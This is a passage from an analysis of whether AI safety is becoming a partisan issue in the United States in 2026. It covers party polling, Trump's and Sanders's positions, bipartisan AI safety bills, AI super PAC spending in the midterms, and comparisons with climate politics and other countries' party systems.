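The new terms support the groups' bet that waiting would bring a better offer, although the election probably improved the terms more than their advertisements did. The bill may also have become harder to pass, because companies have little reason to support a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in force. Democrats will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes they need, and Trump can still veto the bill. But a safety group gives up almost nothing by supporting a floor, since it would lose no state rules or allies. On the table's figures, even a 10 per cent chance of passage is worth 0.6 points, slightly more than the narrow bargain.

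## Is AI safety becoming a party issue?

Trahan's new bill would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and many more to override a veto. Its prospects depend partly on how far AI safety has become a Democratic cause. Voters, party leaders and legislators do not always polarise together. For example, most voters in both parties have long favoured background checks on all gun buyers, but their representatives in Congress remain divided over them.

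### What voters think

In late 2025, Republican and Democratic voters appeared to hold similar views on AI. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Weigel (2025) wrote the same month in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that worries about unchecked AI had no "anchor in one party".

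Pollsters found wider gaps on other questions in 2026. The first row of the table comes from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, described in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). The other rows come from an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of Americans from Ipsos's standing panel, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

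| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative view of AI | 56% | 48% | 33% |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

If a third of NBC's respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be about 5 points, so chance is a poor explanation for a 23-point gap between the parties. The widest gap, 30 points, is on inequality, which Democrats and Republicans disagreed about long before chatbots. But majorities of both parties' supporters saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems or eliminate many jobs.

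Independents dislike AI about as much as Democrats do. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 64 per cent of independents and 61 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of AI, while 53 per cent of Republicans had a favourable one.

None of these questions was about regulation, but in 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if that meant AI developed more slowly. According to Gold, 80 per cent of American adults said yes. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says support was almost as high among Republicans. But Gallup's question didn't mention a party, and a Republican who likes the idea of safety rules may stop supporting a particular bill when she learns who wrote it.

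The questions in Pew's 2025 survey and the October 2026 poll were too different to show whether the parties' voters moved apart between the two. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think it is good for society on balance. To measure a change, pollsters would need to ask the same question in both years.

Question wording also explains most of the confusion about which party voters trust on AI. NBC's respondents chose Republicans over Democrats by 20 per cent to 19, but 33 per cent said neither party was doing well and 24 per cent said the two were about the same. Seven weeks later, Fox found Democrats ahead by 51 per cent to 46. Since 97 per cent of Fox's respondents picked a party, the pollsters probably pressed them to choose. The Democratic lead was also within the margin of error.

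By November, two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. In the same poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Gage reports. That second question doesn't separate voters who are angry about electricity bills from those who fear extinction. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

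CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans told exit pollsters they opposed a new data centre in their area, and that most of them voted Republican anyway. Their party could therefore ignore their opposition without losing most of their votes.

### What party leaders say

Trump opposes binding limits on AI development. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in September he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

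His administration does accept some testing. A 2 June executive order told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A Republican who wants compulsory tests therefore agrees with the president that tests are useful but disagrees about who should decide whether to run them.

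Democratic leaders have no agreed position, and the party's left has sought the strictest limits on AI. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version the next day, with Yassamin Ansari of Arizona among the original sponsors.

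The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, the ban on modification might stop a company from repairing a model's safeguards. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

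The sponsors have defined superintelligence in more than one way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both also include systems able to disempower humanity. A model that only equalled people at many kinds of office work would meet the first definition but not the second, and some people would say such models already exist.

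The sponsors have presented the ban as a task for Democrats. Ansari wrote that it should be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Progressives also see it as a priority for the party's potential presidential candidates, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). This framing could get the bill a hearing in a Democratic Congress, but a Republican who agrees with every clause would have to explain to his voters why he was advancing the other party's agenda.

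### How legislators sponsor bills

The bills in Congress do not divide neatly between the parties.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Testing before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A working way to shut systems down, which the government could order |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Review by the National Security Agency before release |
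| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety plans, audits and incident reports |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) | A ban, and a pause on advanced AI |

Four of the five bills have a lead sponsor from each party, and at least two of those four would impose the kind of compulsory review that Trump's June order rejects. Republican senators have been among the most active supporters of AI rules, and Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. In September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

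Two sponsors are weak evidence of what the rest of either party thinks, though. The AI Risk Evaluation Act has been before the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a co-sponsor and counts 14 Republican members who have not signed on.

The House has a similar minority. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican launched a caucus on AI safety (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Smalley calls their membership notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. The seven make up only about 3 per cent of House Republicans.

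Some disputes over AI safety bills are really about whether federal law should override state law. Ted Lieu, who wrote the kill switch bill with a Republican and joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a law that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has backed pre-emption from the start. The two could agree on every test a developer should run and still vote against each other's bills.

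Votes would be better evidence than signatures, but Congress does not appear to have held a floor vote on compulsory testing of advanced models. The 99 to 1 vote in 2025 was on removing a ban on state laws. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy and building permits that would also protect electricity customers from data centre costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators can work across party lines on AI's effect on electricity costs, which their constituents are paying now, but it is unknown whether they would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

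### What the midterms can and cannot show

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Both main AI election networks claimed success. Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won (59 per cent). Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, backed 48, of whom 41 won (85 per cent), according to NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of that report, including Mississippi's Senate seat, which Wiblin later listed as a Democratic gain.

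Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, where its money could hardly change the result. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning without help, it should expect 38 winners even if its money has no effect. On the same assumption, a group that backs 10 candidates who each have a 40 per cent chance should expect four. If the second group gets five, it has beaten expectations with a much lower win rate than the first, but it would get five or more by luck alone over a third of the time.

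That calculation treats each race as separate, but a national swing affects them all. Most of the Democrats Public First backed won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, in California. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat. A very good Democratic year would produce the same pattern even if the advertisements had no effect. A better study would compare similar districts with and without the money, or neighbouring towns that saw different advertisements for the same candidate.

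The networks' endorsements also did not follow party lines. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz's win was a defeat for Public First, which wants stricter rules. In New York, Alex Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry's money may have defeated one advocate of regulation there without ending political support for regulation.

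Donors also cannot count on the candidates they help elect. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". A former Biden adviser told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI money. He works for a progressive group that wants this to be true, but Donalds's change of position fits his argument.

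Reports of how much AI groups spent range from about $50 million to more than $200 million because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $205 million | Money the two networks raised | Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* |
| At least $117 million | The two networks' spending, with Public First's share by its own count | NDTV Profit |
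| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' election spending in federal records up to 6 November | Gage |
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |

The first total adds the $125 million and $80 million that the two networks raised, and the second adds the at least $54 million and over $63 million that they spent. A group's own count can include issue advertisements and gifts to other committees, which federal records of advertising for or against candidates leave out. Public First, for instance, gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Federal records also omit races for governor, and the final reports were not due until 3 December. Gage's total includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, but Sledge's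 does not.

Leading the Future raised about $125 million and finished with just over $20 million, so it spent roughly twice NDTV Profit's minimum count of $54 million. Staff, state races and issue advertising may account for some of the difference.

The two networks spent most of their money before the general election began. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million on the Bores primary alone, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races. The midterms were therefore a poor test of whether AI money can decide a contest between a Republican and a Democrat.

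Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). If Republican candidates draw the same lesson from the election result, they may criticise AI companies more in 2028, which could bring the parties closer together. Or they could blame their loss on the economy and Trump's unpopularity, and change nothing.

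### Did Biden's order turn Republicans against safety?

Some people in the field blame themselves for Republican opposition. In 2023 they took technical proposals to the administration then in power, and Biden's executive order adopted some of them, including a requirement that developers of the largest models report safety test results. In their view, Republicans had no fixed position until a Democratic president acted, and then they opposed his policy.

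Green-Lowe thinks the order achieved too little to outweigh this drawback, because a company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway. The order's defenders reply that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon and that the order drew attention to testing. Having to report bad test results also gives a company a reason to improve them.

The timing supports the critics. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders that day. The platform's complaint that the AI order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" fits the order's sections on civil rights better than its reporting duty. Trump's officials kept the government's testing centre, though they renamed it twice. Green-Lowe himself found in 2025 that Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic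 risks and were waiting to hear the administration's position.

Political scientists have good evidence that a president can divide the parties by taking up an issue. In *Dividers, Not Uniters*, Frances Lee (2008) studied Senate votes between 1981 and 2004 and found that senators split more along party lines when a matter was on the president's agenda, even if it had little ideological content. A senator from the other party has a reason to deny the president a success, whatever she thinks of the policy. By that reasoning, any president who took up AI safety would have made some members of the other party less willing to support it.

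Voters take cues from leaders as well. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave students a generous or a harsh welfare proposal and told some of them which party supported it. Among students who weren't told, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. Those who were told tended to follow their party even when the plan contradicted their usual views. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used the fact that Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he had taken.

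These experiments measured reactions to a single message, whereas voters hear about AI from their employers, their children and news of cyber attacks as well as from Trump. But the results suggest that the Republican support for safety rules found in polls could shrink if he campaigned hard against a particular bill.

A pollster could separate loyalty to Trump from dislike of Democrats by describing compulsory testing to three random groups of Republicans, telling the second that Trump opposes it and the third that Democrats in Congress support it. If support were 70 per cent in the first group, 50 in the second and 65 in the third, Trump's opposition would have lowered support by 20 points and the Democrats' backing by only 5. In that case, advocates would gain more by finding Republicans whom voters trust than by keeping Democrats quiet.

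An issue can become prominent without becoming partisan. The hole in the ozone layer was major news in the 1980s, but Ronald Reagan backed the treaty to protect the layer, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 in 1988. Industry was developing substitutes for the harmful chemicals, so the treaty threatened fewer jobs than a limit on fossil fuels would have. AI became far more prominent in 2026, and Republicans kept putting their names to safety bills.

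Voters in both parties can agree on an issue and later split, as they did on climate change. In the late 1990s, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 points, as Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed that year in *A Widening Gap*. Republicans and Democrats gave Pew similar answers about AI in 2025, but their views could also diverge by 2035.

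In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Democratic politicians' messages on climate were common in the news and that Republican scepticism tended to follow them, which suggests that some Republicans were reacting against Democrats. This finding should worry supporters of a ban on superintelligence who want it to be a Democratic slogan.

The comparison with climate change is imperfect. Restrictions on fossil fuels threaten whole regions that depend on coal or oil, and many of those regions vote Republican. AI companies employ far fewer people, and some of their own leaders have asked for regulation. Many of Trump's supporters also distrust Silicon Valley, so a Republican who attacks AI companies can sound loyal to her voters even when contradicting the president. On the other hand, climate scientists agree much more about warming than AI experts do about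 extinction, so a politician who dismisses extinction can more easily find an expert to quote.

Biden's order probably helped Trump present AI rules as a Democratic project, but it explains the later opposition to regulation less well. The state bill that the White House called "unfixable" came from a Utah Republican, and AI industry leaders had their own reasons to oppose regulation and the money to do it. If advocates had refused to work with Biden, they would have lost the order and might well have faced much the same opponents.

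### Other party systems

In Britain, the main disagreement over superintelligence is between ministers and backbenchers of several parties. A Conservative can attack Labour for failing to regulate AI, but a Republican in Washington who makes the same criticism of Trump is attacking a president from his own party.

Cross-party agreement in Britain is also more fragile than a list of signatories suggests. If the opposition leader decided to fight AI regulation, party discipline could turn most of her MPs against it within days. Canadian party leaders have similar power. In both countries, a whipped vote mainly reflects the leaders' decision, so an unwhipped vote or a signature is better evidence of what individual members think.

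The European Parliament has no governing party, so a majority needs votes from several political groups. It passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, a margin that would be very hard to reach if its groups split the way Congress does. Few European voters follow what the Parliament's leaders say, so party cues from Brussels are probably weaker than those from the White House. But broad support did not protect the Act's timetable, which the EU relaxed two years later because standards were late and there were complaints about the burden on business. European advocates have more to fear from general pressure to deregulate than from one hostile party.

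### What the next Congress could show

From January 2027, Democrats will control which bills reach the floor, so Republicans in Congress may have to vote on AI safety instead of leaving it in committee. To override a veto, Democrats would need votes from 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 of the roughly 173 in the House. Seven Republicans have joined the safety caucus so far, though new members could join in January.

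Wiblin expects agreement to come most easily on stopping China from stealing American models and on enforcing chip export controls, and thinks some measures could win 70 to 90 Senate votes. Whistleblower protection, incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers might also attract large majorities. Most of these measures would burden companies less than compulsory testing would. If Republicans voted for chip controls and against testing, that would suggest the parties agree more on China than on safety.

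A party-line vote would also be hard to interpret. If nearly every Republican voted against Trahan's bill on the floor, they might be objecting to the state laws it would leave in place. Separate votes on testing and pre-emption would make their reasons clearer, but party leaders often combine such questions because each side wants something in return.

Democratic leaders also have to decide whether they want a law or an election issue for 2028. A bill written to attract 11 Republican senators would probably look like the kill switch bill. Sanders's bill could instead force Republicans to vote against a ban and give Democratic candidates something to campaign on, though Trump would almost certainly veto it if it passed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own powers,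 according to Lau and colleagues. A panel with equal numbers from each party would be one of the easier ways for him to show that he wants Republican votes.
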